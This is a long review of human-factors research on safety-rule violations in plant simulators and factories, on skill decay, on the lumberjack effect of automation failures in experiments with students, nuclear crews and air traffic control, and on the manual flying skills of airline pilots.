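The largest experiment had 497 participants, most of them engineering students, and each session took nearly five hours. Brandhorst and Kluge (2021), in *Unintended Detrimental Effects of the Combination of Several Safety Measures*, told participants that they were helping to improve a training course and could earn up to 50 euros, depending on how well they did. They ran the plant for a simulated year of 48 weeks, starting it up once a week. After 12 weeks, most of them read a made-up newspaper article about an accident at another of the company's plants, and the safe procedure became compulsory. The software then audited them nine times in the remaining 36 weeks. Participants knew they would be audited but not how many times. At the end, the experimenters clinked coins as though counting out each person's earnings, then paid everyone 50 euros.

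The experiment varied four factors, which gave 24 versions with about 20 people in each. Participants believed that their pay depended on output, on carrying out the steps safely, or half on each. Audits either punished violations or rewarded compliance. The audit feedback gave either the verdict alone or the verdict and a list of every step the participant had taken. The screen showed earnings either as gains or as losses from the weekly maximum of 1 euro, so a week's pay of 0.80 euros appeared as 0.80 or as −0.20.

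Consider a participant whose pay depends on output and who faces punishment. A safe start-up earns at most 0.80 euros and a fast one 1 euro, but an audit that detects a violation cancels the whole week's pay. Over 36 weeks with nine audits, the most that a participant can earn is:

| | Always safe | Always fast |
|---|---|---|
| Pay before audits | 36 × 0.80 = 28.80 | 36 × 1.00 = 36.00 |
| Lost in nine audits | 0 | 9 × 1.00 = 9.00 |
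| Total in euros | 28.80 | 27.00 |
| Average per week | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Always breaking the rule therefore earns 1.80 euros less over the period. If the chance of an audit in any week is p, a violation earns 1 − p euros on average, which is more than 0.80 only when p is below 20 per cent. The true rate was 25 per cent, so a participant who knew it and cared only about money would have complied. But participants had to guess the rate, and someone who had seen no audit for several weeks could reasonably have guessed too low. Each undetected violation also earned an extra 0.20 euros at once, while the 0.80 lost in an audit came later, if at all.

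Under the reward system, a participant who complied received a bonus of 0.80 euros at each audit. Nine bonuses add 7.20 euros, so always complying and always violating both pay 36 euros. Brandhorst and Kluge used the same sums in their other 2021 experiment. Including the 12 euros available in the first quarter, they get 40.80 euros for complying under punishment and, in their table, about 40 for violating. The exact figure for violating is 39, but the two totals are close enough for their purpose of making neither choice clearly better paid.

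### What changed behaviour

The table gives the average number of violations, out of a possible 36. The figures marked "about" are averages of the subgroup results that Brandhorst and Kluge report.

| Factor | Version | Average violations |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of pay | Output only | 7.08 |
| | Half output, half safety | 2.80 |
| | Safety only | 2.42 |
| Audit | Punishes violations | about 3.6 |
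| | Rewards compliance | about 4.8 |
| Feedback | Verdict only | about 3.4 |
| | Every step listed | about 5.0 |
| Display | Gains | about 4.0 |
| | Losses | about 4.4 |

Only the basis of pay had a statistically significant effect on its own. The choice between punishment and reward made no reliable difference. People paid for output broke the rule in 20 per cent of weeks, compared with 8 per cent for people who earned half their pay for safety. Both groups had to follow the same safe procedure, but only the first group lost money by following it. Removing that loss cut violations by about 60 per cent.

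The even lower figure for people paid only for safety measures something different. They learned the safe procedure first. The company then announced a price rise and made the fast procedure compulsory, while still paying them for safe steps. Breaking the rule therefore meant starting the plant up safely, and the low figure shows that they usually obeyed an order to use the more dangerous procedure, although it paid them less. Brandhorst and Kluge take the result as evidence that companies should present rules in terms of safety. It could equally reflect obedience, or the fact that the fast procedure is less work, with 10 steps instead of 13.

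The University of Amsterdam's *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025) describes experiments with over 14,000 participants, which suggest that people comply because they respect rules and are sensitive to what others expect. That may be why even the group paid for output complied in four weeks out of five.

The averages also don't show how differently individuals behaved. In the group paid for output, the standard deviation was 10.3 violations, larger than the average of 7.08. Since nobody can commit fewer than zero violations, many people rarely broke the rule while some broke it in most weeks. Counting each start-up as either safe or unsafe also simplifies what people did. Brandhorst and Kluge's *The Spectrum of Safety-Related Rule Violations* (2016), an analysis of 152 participants, describes a range of strategies between complying and violating.

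### Safety measures that backfire

Some combinations of measures did worse than either measure alone. Among people whom the company rewarded for complying, those who saw a list of their steps after each audit broke the rule an average of 6.26 times, compared with 3.33 for those who saw only the verdict. With punishment, the two kinds of feedback gave nearly the same result. The list showed correctly performed steps in green, so someone who carried out the forbidden procedure without a mistake could see an entirely green list. A line of text underneath still reported the violation, but the colours may have taught participants to perform the forbidden procedure correctly.

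The companion study gave a similar result. Brandhorst and Kluge paid all 166 engineering students for output, so safety always cost them money. Students who received step-by-step feedback violated the rule 7.47 times on average, against 4.72 for those who saw only the verdict. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Nearly all of the difference came from students whose screens displayed earnings as gains, who averaged 10.10 violations with step-by-step feedback and 3.61 without it. Violations were also more frequent overall with step-by-step feedback in the larger experiment, but that difference could have been due to chance.

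The larger experiment produced two more interactions of this sort. When earnings appeared as gains, people broke the rule 2.60 times under punishment and 5.39 times under reward, but when earnings appeared as losses the two figures were almost equal. The effect of the display also depended on what the company paid for. Brandhorst and Kluge did not predict any of these patterns, and each accounts for only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour, so they are weaker evidence than the effect of pay.

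Von der Heyde found that people who knew exactly how likely an audit was broke the rule more often than people with vague information or none. They also broke it more often just after an audit. Researchers call this the bomb crater effect, after soldiers' belief that a shell will not hit the same place twice. Under the pay rules, anyone who believed another audit was unlikely would expect to earn more by breaking the rule. In another of her experiments, audits in the first half of the year kept violations down only until the audits stopped. Audits held only in the second half did not change participants' behavior.

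*Incentive Schemes Increase Risky Behavior in a Safety-Critical Working Task* (Brandhorst and Kluge, 2022) found that two bonus schemes led to more rule violations than ordinary weekly pay. One scheme promised a bonus at the end, and the other gave participants 50 euros at the start, part of which they might have to repay. Both required participants to reach 90 per cent of the targets for output and for safety, so breaking the rule could cost them money. The experiment had only 59 participants, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 251, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result fits the Canada Energy Regulator's account of production bonuses that contributed to a broken rule.

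### Forgetting the safe procedure

Operators can follow a procedure only if they remember it. In addition to the 2013 experiment, one of von der Heyde's experiments found that people with more skill and knowledge broke the rule less often. The companion study found no such link, but its participants correctly filled in an average of 6.84 of the 7 blanks in a test on the safe procedure, so their scores varied too little to show the effect of lacking knowledge.

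These people had learned the procedure only hours before, while operators in a real plant may go months without using it. *Counteracting skill decay* (Kluge and Frank, 2014) used WaTrSim to study how to maintain such a skill, in two experiments with 68 people each. According to the conference slides *Cognitive Readiness* (Kluge, 2016), participants learned an 11-step start-up, some came back a week later for a 20-minute refresher, and everyone took a test two weeks after the original training. The control groups had no refresher.

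In one experiment, participants either practised the start-up or demonstrated the skill as a refresher. Both refreshers preserved the skill, though those who demonstrated it reported more mental effort. In the other, participants either rehearsed the steps symbolically, without operating the plant, or were tested on their knowledge of the procedure. They remembered the procedure but became moderately worse at carrying it out. Operators could therefore pass a written exam after losing some of their skill, which agrees with Bainbridge's view that people learn a process by acting on it.

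Running a plant normally does not preserve the skill of starting it up. Kluge describes an experiment in which one group returned for 20-minute sessions of routine operation during a three-week gap and another did not. She concluded that normal operation alone does not keep people ready for unusual tasks. Bainbridge's suggestion that operators control the process by hand for part of each shift would therefore maintain the skills used in those periods, but not those needed for a start-up or an unfamiliar failure.

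Kluge and colleagues trained 76 engineering students to start a simulated plant, tested them again two weeks later, and gave half of them a refresher in between. To put some of them under stress just before the second test, the researchers gave them a mock job interview and made them count backwards in steps of 17 in front of a camera and two unsmiling assessors. The students then had three minutes to start the plant while reporting the level of one tank every 50 seconds. Those without a refresher did significantly worse. Stress did not change output, but it made the students worse at reporting the tank level. In an emergency, an operator might therefore complete a practised sequence correctly and still miss a reading that shows something else going wrong.

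The experiments probably understate how much skill operators lose in practice, because two or three weeks is a short gap. But students with a couple of hours' training may forget faster than someone who has worked at a plant for years. Kluge's group has also tried software that directs the operator's eyes to the next control, and she thinks it may partly make up for lost skill. Someone must work out the right sequence in advance, so the software would be of little use in a failure the designers had not foreseen.

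### Why workers break rules in a real factory

The students' main reason for breaking the rule was money. Mascini (2005), in *The Blameworthiness of Health and Safety Rule Violations*, found other reasons at a Dutch factory that made coke from coal. Its workers handled flammable, explosive and harmful chemicals, and its accident rate had stayed above average despite heavy spending on safety. He accompanied the shifts for a month in 1995, and in 1998 he collected 104 questionnaires and held 69 interviews among the staff of about 270. The staff rated healthy and safe production at 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5 and followed most rules without hesitation, but they regularly broke some.

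Some violations saved effort. After moving his fire hose and extinguishers to another oven, a repairman remembered two bolts that still needed grinding. He ground the bolts without the equipment while a colleague kept watch for supervisors. Mascini considers such a worker blameworthy because nothing stopped him from complying.

Other workers broke rules because their superiors wanted them to. One operator refused to let a crane lower him into a large vessel in a container meant for scaffold pipes. His supervisor went down instead, and afterwards often reminded him that the job had gone well. Mascini is less inclined to blame workers in this position, because their superior may punish them for refusing, and they will probably be blamed if they obey and something goes wrong.

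Most often, workers broke a rule because they thought it was pointless or even harmful. One repairman said he would need half an hour to fetch the form and equipment for a weld that took three minutes, so he used a fire hose that was already there. Mascini also cites a study in which managers called it foolhardy when electricians on high-voltage lines left off some of their protective equipment, but the electricians had a good reason, since the equipment blocked their view of the work.

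WaTrSim has no counterpart to these cases, because its safe procedure is safer by design and participants have no reason to doubt it. In the factory, people disagreed about whether the rule was right, and experience could make them less willing to follow it. A shipping supervisor told his staff always to shut off the gas before a certain job, but did not always do so himself. He knew he had 20 minutes before the gas returned, and he trusted himself to react if it came early. He may have been right, but Mascini notes that people tend to see less risk in what they control themselves. So the finding that knowledge goes with compliance may hold for novices who have just learned a good rule, but not for experts who think they know better.

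Mascini studied workers' reasons for violations, and did not measure whether the violations caused accidents. His evidence comes from one factory in the 1990s and depends on what people were willing to tell him. But it shows pressures that are absent in the laboratory. Brandhorst and Kluge acknowledge that their participants worked without colleagues or superiors and that they could not create a believable danger. A reviewer of their paper also questioned how closely the simulation reproduced real experience.

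The stakes were also small. Complying for the whole year cost a student at most 7.20 euros, and a violation could not injure anyone. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, because real danger might make people more careful, but the fear of losing a job could be a stronger incentive to break rules than 20 cents a week. Brandhorst and Kluge cite surveys in which between 62 and 95 per cent of workers, depending on the industry, said they could not finish their work on time if they followed every safety rule.

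The main limitation of WaTrSim as evidence about emergencies is that nothing has gone wrong when the participant makes the choice. The controls work, the safe procedure is known, and the only reason to avoid it is the loss of output. An operator whose plant is already in danger may have to give something up without knowing which action is safe. An inspector at the coke factory described the closest case in this evidence. Welding in the gas-cleaning area normally required a permit, fire extinguishers and a test for carbon monoxide, but once, when something went wrong there, the team did only the test before starting work.

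## Experiments with failing automation, from students to reactor crews

The controls in WaTrSim always worked. In other experiments, researchers make the automation fail while people are using it and measure how well they take over. The best-known finding is the lumberjack effect: the more automation improves routine performance, the more performance suffers when the automation fails. The name comes from a saying about trees, that the higher they are, the farther they fall. Most of the evidence comes from students, and researchers still disagree about whether the effect holds for licensed operators.

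### How to rank automation

In 2014 the psychologist Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. To rank the automation, they divided work into four stages: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, for example, a machine could draw attention to an abnormal symptom, combine several symptoms into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the pump that delivers the drug. A machine ranks higher if it does more of the work within a stage or takes on a later one, so an aid that recommends a treatment ranks above one that only names the disease.

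Ranks show which machine is more automated but not by how much. They also can't show whether a machine that does all the analysis is more automated than one that does a little of the analysis and a little of the treatment, but none of the 18 experiments made that kind of comparison.

Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so Onnasch's team ranked the results too. Two conditions shared a rank unless the difference between them was statistically significant. The team then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if more automation always goes with a higher rank on the other measure, −1 if it always goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no pattern.

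Suppose an experiment compares three aids, A, B and C, with automation ranks of 1, 2 and 3. People do equally well with A and B and significantly better with C, so the performance ranks are 1.5, 1.5 and 3. There are three pairs of aids. In two of them (A and C, B and C) the more automated aid gives the better performance, in none does it give the worse, and the remaining pair is tied. The version of tau that allows for ties is

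tau = (2 − 0) / √(3 pairs × 2 untied pairs) = 0.816

If C had been worse than the other two, tau would have been −0.816. Onnasch's team calculated tau for each experiment and averaged the results.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | As automation increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | Performance improves |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.337 | Performance worsens |
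| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | Awareness falls |
| Workload | 12 | −.242 | Workload falls |

The result for workload narrowly missed statistical significance, and the result for situation awareness narrowly reached it. Nine experiments measured return-to-manual performance, which is how well people do the task by hand after the automation has broken down completely. People did worse after more automation in five of them, about the same in three, and better in one. The nine values were −1, −.837, −.816, −.408, −.333, 0, 0, .025 and .333, with an average of about −.34.

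Tau also measures how consistent an order is, not how large the differences are. An aid that left people two seconds slower could produce the same tau as one that left them helpless, provided both differences were statistically significant. The average of −.337 therefore supports the claim that return-to-manual performance tends to get worse, but a designer cannot use it to estimate how much worse.

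### When the machine chooses the action

Onnasch's team thought the important boundary lay between automation that analyses a situation and automation that chooses what to do about it. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance, so the improvement in the first and the decline in the second were both more consistent than in the full set. The team's explanation was that people lose track of the state of the system when a machine chooses actions for them. They advised designers to keep operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever return-to-manual performance would matter. They also rejected the popular rule that a medium degree of automation is best, because each increase seemed to do some further harm.

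The figure of −.90 is weaker evidence than it appears, because only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, and both came from the Berlin laboratory where Onnasch worked. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) describe one of them in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system kept oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits until a valve or sensor broke. The student then had to find the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took.

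One group worked without help throughout. The others worked alone for a 40-minute block, with an aid for three blocks, and alone again for the last. The simplest aid gave a diagnosis, the second also listed recommended actions, and the most automated one also carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. While the aids worked, their users diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with 91 per cent for the group without help. Students with the most automated aid identified a fault in 20.9 seconds on average, and the other two aided groups took about 28 seconds.

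Without the aids, every group could still diagnose faults. The students whose aid had carried out the actions were slightly worse at keeping the oxygen within limits than they had been at the start. The other two aided groups, including the students who had received recommendations but acted on them by hand, had improved considerably. In this experiment, the harm appeared when the machine began to carry out the actions, one stage later than the boundary that Onnasch's team proposed. Manzey and colleagues called the evidence weak and thought that a few hours in a laboratory might understate the effect of years of automation on an operator.

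*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of automation in a larger experiment with 204 students, who had to keep aircraft in a simulated sector of airspace from coming too close to one another. For half of the students, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass safely, so the student had to judge which ones to separate. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts by ordering one of the two aircraft to climb 1,000 feet. Each student faced 30 conflicts in 90 minutes, and the software missed the same six for everyone.

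The students with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the conflicts the software had missed, counting only the conflicts they caught. They dealt with about as many as the other students, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the National Research Council's terms, automation increased the time required, but the time available was usually long enough to cover the increase. The same 12 seconds would matter more to a controller with only 20 seconds to act.

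Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so the experiment cannot show why the students were slower. Every three minutes, the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the software and engagement on a scale of 1 to 10. When a student's workload was one point above their own average, the odds that they would catch the next missed conflict were lower by a factor of 1.75. A similar rise in fatigue lowered the odds by a factor of 1.4. A rise in trust improved them, perhaps because students trusted the software more once they had learned to predict it.

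The researchers hoped that a system could one day use such ratings to determine when to hand work back to the operator. But in an earlier experiment from the same group, rising trust had made people slower to take over, and rising fatigue had made some of them faster. Neither result appeared in the later experiment, although it used the same highly automated condition and the same number of people. A system that adjusts to the operator's mood would need to be based on more consistent findings.

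### When the machine gives wrong advice

An aid that gives a wrong answer can be more dangerous than one that stops working, which at least leaves the operator free to think. The Berlin experiments also tested wrong answers. Near the end of the aided blocks, after 18 correct diagnoses, the aid misdiagnosed a fault. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 ordered the repair it suggested. In the group without an aid, 13 of the 14 students identified the same fault correctly.

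The degree of automation made no significant difference here. The wrong diagnosis misled six students with the simplest aid, seven whose aid also gave recommendations and five whose aid would carry out the actions. All three aids gave the same diagnosis, and that seems to have been enough to mislead them. Keeping people involved in choosing actions may preserve their ability to take over, but it does not protect them from a wrong diagnosis.

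The software logged every reading that each student opened. Of these 18 students, 11 had opened all the readings they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, so most of them had not simply stopped checking. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the numbers did not fit, while those who missed it kept to their usual speed. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing.

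To test the idea, they ran a second experiment with 88 students, all of whom used the most automated aid. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as each student responded to it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. The diagnosis misled 11 students. Six had skipped a necessary reading, four had opened everything but could not correctly recall what they had seen, and one knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway. If this holds in real control rooms, a record that an operator opened the right screens is poor evidence that they checked the aid's diagnosis.

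The experiment also tested whether people rely less on an aid after they have seen it fail. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. At the end, the aid misled 2 of these 44 students (4.5 per cent), compared with 9 of the 44 (20.4 per cent) who had not seen it fail. During training, the researchers had told everyone that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses, but this warning was evidently less effective than seeing the aid fail once.

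Students who saw an early failure trusted the aid much less afterwards, and their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to roughly its original level. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. Over the session, they looked at 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, against 92.0 per cent for the other students.

This is encouraging for training designers, and an earlier experiment by the same researchers had a result in the same direction. But the numbers are small. If the aid had misled one student fewer in one group and one more in the other, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. The early failure was also the same kind as the later one and came at most a few hours before it, so the experiment cannot show whether a staged failure still protects an operator a year later or prepares them for a different kind of fault.

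### Do licensed crews differ?

Onnasch's team pooled 18 experiments, all but four of which used students. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) examined the other four. One recruited military staff who were new to the task, and another gave military staff a task from an imagined future. The remaining two tested airline pilots and air traffic controllers on work close to their own. Only the experiment with controllers measured return-to-manual performance, and the degree of automation had no significant effect on any measure in it. Until then, there was therefore very little evidence that experts lose their ability to take over.

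Two years later, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) published their own experiment, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, with eight three-person licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator. The crews carried out a routine test of the valves that relieve pressure in the reactor, while a computerised procedure system guided them through the steps. Each crew used four versions of the system, ranging from one that left the steps to the crew to one that did much of the work itself.

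In every scenario, one relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not continue because its next step required all the valves to be closed. The crew had to realise that they could shut off the line with a second valve, called a block valve. Later the researchers added another disturbance, such as a leak, and then an automatic reactor shutdown. Both made the plant use its relief valves again, and unless the crew closed the block valve quickly, the reactor would lose coolant and its temperature would fall too fast.

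The crews handled the stuck valve about as well with more automation as with less, and they reported no significant difference in workload. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

### The reply

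Christopher Wickens, who coined the term lumberjack effect, published a reply with three colleagues in 2020. Three of the four had co-written the meta-analysis. They welcomed an experiment with real operators but argued that it had not tested their claim.

Their main objection was that the automation never failed. A valve in the plant stuck, but the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns people who lose help they have come to depend on, and there is no reason a better aid should make a crew worse at handling a broken valve. This is a strong point against the broader conclusion, but the procedure system did stop when the plant no longer matched its designers' assumptions. Mica Endsley, who agreed with most of the other objections, sided with Jamieson and Skraaning on this one because many real failures resemble the one they tested. Still, the system did not disappear,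 and the published descriptions do not mention it giving wrong instructions, so the experiment does not show what the crews would have done in either case.

Wickens and colleagues also doubted that eight crews were enough to reveal a difference if one existed. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that their experiment might have been too small to detect some effects. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series, which by their calculation gave them a 94 per cent chance of finding a real effect. They still found no effect, and the results were not close to significance. This answers much of the objection, although the 94 per cent figure depends on how large an effect they assumed.

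Another objection was that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could show only half of the trade-off, as Jamieson and Skraaning had acknowledged in their paper. Without that measure, nobody can tell how much the more automated versions helped. If they barely changed the crews' work, the crews had little help to depend on, and there was little reason to expect a loss when the automation failed.

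The dispute over situation awareness is harder to settle. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings were, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of plant experts. Wickens and colleagues replied that knowing which readings matter is different from knowing what they currently show. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing that the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues suspected that the ratings partly measured general knowledge of the plant, which licensed operators have anyway.

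Jamieson and Skraaning answered that no measure of situation awareness is well established for process plants. They had developed their questionnaire from an earlier measure, which tracked operators' eyes to see whether they looked at the important displays. That earlier measure had correlated moderately with a standard one in two studies, but Jamieson and Skraaning cited no similar check of the questionnaire. They could fairly add that the meta-analysis also used loose measures, since it counted some kinds of operator error as signs of lost awareness. Still, situation awareness begins with knowing the system's current state, which the questionnaire did not ask about.

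Finally, the operators reported feeling more out of touch with the process as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight because their model tests concerned performance and because new technology often makes people uneasy. Wickens and colleagues thought it was the closest thing in the study to a direct test of their idea. Shayne Loft, one of the researchers in the air traffic experiment, also thought it deserved attention. Experts learn to judge when a situation is about to exceed their capacity, and may notice the danger before their performance suffers.

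The exchange leaves a narrower conclusion than either side's summary. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that a more automated procedure guide does not make trained crews much worse at handling a fault in the plant, but it does not show that they would cope equally well with a fault in the guide.

### What counts as an automation failure

The argument over the stuck valve was partly about the meaning of "automation failure", and Skraaning and Jamieson responded in 2023 with a taxonomy. It includes the elementary and systemic failures introduced earlier and two other groups. In a breakdown of interaction, the design makes the automation hard to work with, for example because it switches into a mode the operator cannot see or blocks an action the operator needs to take. Human and organisational slips include setting up the automation wrongly, misunderstanding its logic or running it without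 enough training.

Skraaning gives several examples of systemic failure that would be hard to reproduce in a student laboratory. An automatic system may keep working toward its normal goal because it has not detected that a pump has broken, or its logic may contain a weakness that appears only in rare circumstances. The researchers wanted experimenters to stage failures like these. Most experiments only make the automation miss something or stop without explanation.

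The journal invited commentaries and published 15. One reviewed 164 experiments on automated driving and found only two that had used a systemic failure. Most had tested unexpected changes in what the automation was doing, often a request for the driver to take over. Loft conceded that in most experiments, including his own, failures come at random, so participants can learn how often the automation fails but not when to expect it. In aviation and defence, he had seen operators learn the circumstances in which their equipment was unreliable and prepare for them. Laboratory results may therefore underestimate how well experienced operators handle familiar kinds of failure.

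Endsley thought the taxonomy mixed causes with effects. If badly designed controls led someone to switch off the automation by accident, for example, the taxonomy would count this as a human slip. She also thought it risked blaming operators for problems that designers and employers had created, and she saw no evidence that people respond differently to the different kinds of failure, which is what a designer would need to know.

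In their rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson reworded some entries in their taxonomy to avoid blaming operators, and pointed out that they had already attributed most slips to causes such as poor training or fatigue. They said they had meant the taxonomy as a source of realistic scenarios for experiments, not as a model of cause and effect. They accepted the remaining criticism, that nobody had yet shown how much the kind of failure matters.

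Endsley also reopened the argument about the nuclear experiment. She suggested that crews who had seen one valve stick would expect another, which would make the later scenarios too easy, and that the crews had no competing tasks. The rejoinder added details missing from the original paper. The crews were dealing with several problems at once. Some licensed crews never thought of using the block valve, a simple remedy, even after they had watched the valve stick, and others used it in one scenario but were slow to use it in the next. The task was therefore hard enough to reveal a difference.

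Endsley and her opponents also disagree about what would count as evidence against the lumberjack effect. For Endsley, the effect means that more automation makes failures of awareness more likely, though the odds also depend on competing tasks, display design and operator training. A few experiments that find no effect cannot refute a claim about likelihood. She pointed to a review of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, 58 per cent of which she classed as cases where pilots were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. The review shows that experts can fail in this way, but because it covers only accidents and incidents, it cannot show how often experts using the same automation coped.

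Jamieson and Skraaning read the model as a general prediction about what happens as automation increases. They argue that if it holds only under certain conditions, its supporters should revise it to say which ones. That would help designers, who learn little from hearing that the effect may or may not appear. But Endsley's reading fits the evidence better, because the individual experiments in the meta-analysis had already produced mixed results on whether more automation made return-to-manual performance worse. Loft suggested that future studies use Bayesian statistics, which, unlike the usual tests, can measure how strongly a result supports the absence of an effect.

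In October 2024, Skraaning described experiments planned by the Halden Project that could help resolve the dispute. Operators will supervise a simulated small modular reactor in which the automation hides a fault or two automatic systems work against each other. Researchers will measure how these failures affect operators' performance and then test ways of helping them. A small trial of the method used two former control room operators, and the pandemic then delayed the work with licensed ones. Skraaning's timeline ran to 2026, but he reported no results. Each operator will work alone, so the experiments will leave out the help crew members can give by questioning a colleague's explanation.

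### Students in place of operators

Licensed operators are hard to recruit, which is why experiments like the one at Halden have so few of them. The NRC has tried to find out when students can stand in for them. *Novices as Models of Expert Operators* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 students with 18 expert operators on the same touchscreen simulator, and with 30 more experts on a simulator with traditional panels. Participants checked that an instrument was in the right state, watched a reading for changes, and opened or closed controls.

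The students rated their workload about the same as the experts who used the same simulator. Heart and brain measurements showed no significant difference between those two groups either. But the experts' ratings were somewhat lower on average, and with only 18 experts, the comparison could have missed a real difference.

The similarity was also partly a result of the design. In an approach the researchers call "equal but different", they cut the number of controls on the students' panels by 43 per cent and simplified the procedures, so that a novice would experience about the same mental load as an expert doing the full job. This makes students useful for comparing two displays or finding a badly placed control, but it leaves out most of what an expert knows, such as how the plant behaves and what a strange combination of readings might mean. Equal workload on these tasks therefore does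 not show whether students and operators would respond alike when the automation failed.

In a later analysis, the NRC found that students and operators both rated their workload lower than physiological measurements implied and needed repeated attempts to carry out some actions. Expertise seems to reduce simple mistakes. In a Korean comparison using a simplified plant simulation, nuclear engineering students made 6 errors in 1,370 opportunities to read an indicator, and licensed operators made none in 1,417.

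The NRC's facility later studied automation itself. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues had 45 students carry out an emergency procedure for a plant that had lost all its alternating current. In one version, the automation waited for the student to approve each step, and in the other it went ahead unless the student stopped it within a set time. The researchers expected the second version to reduce workload, but it increased workload in some tasks because the students felt more rushed. It also made them respond faster in only some tasks. Students who expected automation to be perfect reported a higher workload, and their performance varied more.

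The automation gave a wrong result in 2 of the 17 checks in each scenario. The researchers measured how quickly the students responded but did not report how many caught the errors, so the experiment adds little evidence about over-reliance. Researchers also played the other two members of each crew from a script, so the student never had a colleague who might spot a mistake unprompted or confidently agree with a wrong result.

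## Simulator tests of airline pilots

Airline pilots are easier to recruit than reactor operators, and they train in full-scope simulators. Researchers have used these simulators to test how well experienced pilots fly with the automation off and respond to unexpected emergencies.

### Flying by hand

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines at a NASA research centre in California. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, nearly three-quarters of that time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which holds the planned route and tracks the aircraft's progress along it.

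A crew can switch off an airliner's automation in layers. The autopilot moves the controls, and the autothrottle sets the engine power. The flight director works out the pitch and bank needed and marks them on the display, so a pilot flying by hand only has to follow the marks. Without it, the pilot flies on "raw data", scanning the instruments and judging each correction. All 16 pilots had learned to fly on raw data in basic training, but only two still practised it even occasionally. Eleven sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on.

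The pilots flew an arrival, an approach to landing and a missed approach, in which the pilot gives up the landing and climbs away. Casner and colleagues counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or when the course indicator moved as far as it could go.

| Error | All automation on | By hand, with flight director and autothrottle | By hand, on raw data |
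|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: speed | 4 of 48 (8%) | 11 of 48 (23%) | 7 of 48 (15%) |
| Arrival: altitude | 1 of 48 (2%) | 5 of 48 (10%) | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Arrival: course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Approach: speed | not flown | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 (6%) |
| Approach: landing path | not flown | 0 of 32 | 3 of 32 (9%) |
| Missed approach: speed | not flown | 2 of 32 (6%) | 12 of 32 (38%) |
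| Missed approach: course | not flown | 1 of 16 (6%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |

On the arrival and approach, neither the level of automation nor recent practice made a statistically significant difference. Pilots kept to their assigned speeds slightly better on raw data than when the autothrottle controlled the power. Casner and colleagues suspected that the autothrottle, or pilots' understanding of it, causes trouble when the autopilot is off. But when pilots did miss an assigned speed, their errors were larger on raw data, averaging 42 knots against 15 with the autothrottle.

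The missed approach was harder because the pilot has to do a lot in a short time. The odds of a speed error were nine times higher when pilots flew on raw data than when they used the flight director. Even so, Casner and colleagues judged that pilots had retained their hand-flying and instrument-scanning skills reasonably well. The few who strayed from the landing path noticed quickly and climbed away to try again.

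### Keeping track of the flight

The researchers also took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons. The pilot has to tune each beacon, follow the chart and reset the equipment at each point of the route. All 16 had learned the method, but none still practised it.

The pilots could still work the equipment. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, and all but one flew to it. They made their mistakes in following the plan. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Four did not set the course for the final approach and passed at least two nautical miles east of the missed approach point, where a pilot who cannot see the runway must give up the landing. Another three announced that point at least three miles too early or too late. Three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and six flew the wrong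 heading as they climbed away. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots who use automation retain their hand-flying skills better than their thinking skills. The error counts support this less strongly than the descriptions of the errors do. Across all assignments, pilots made errors in 34 of 336 (10 per cent) when flying by hand on raw data and in 27 of 160 (17 per cent) when navigating by beacon, but part of this gap could reflect differences in the difficulty of the tasks. The kinds of error differ more than the rates. A pilot who is 15 knots too fast can see it on the speed display, but a pilot who has forgotten a descent has nothing to prompt them. The missed altitudes in the beacon test were wrong by 4,686 feet on average.

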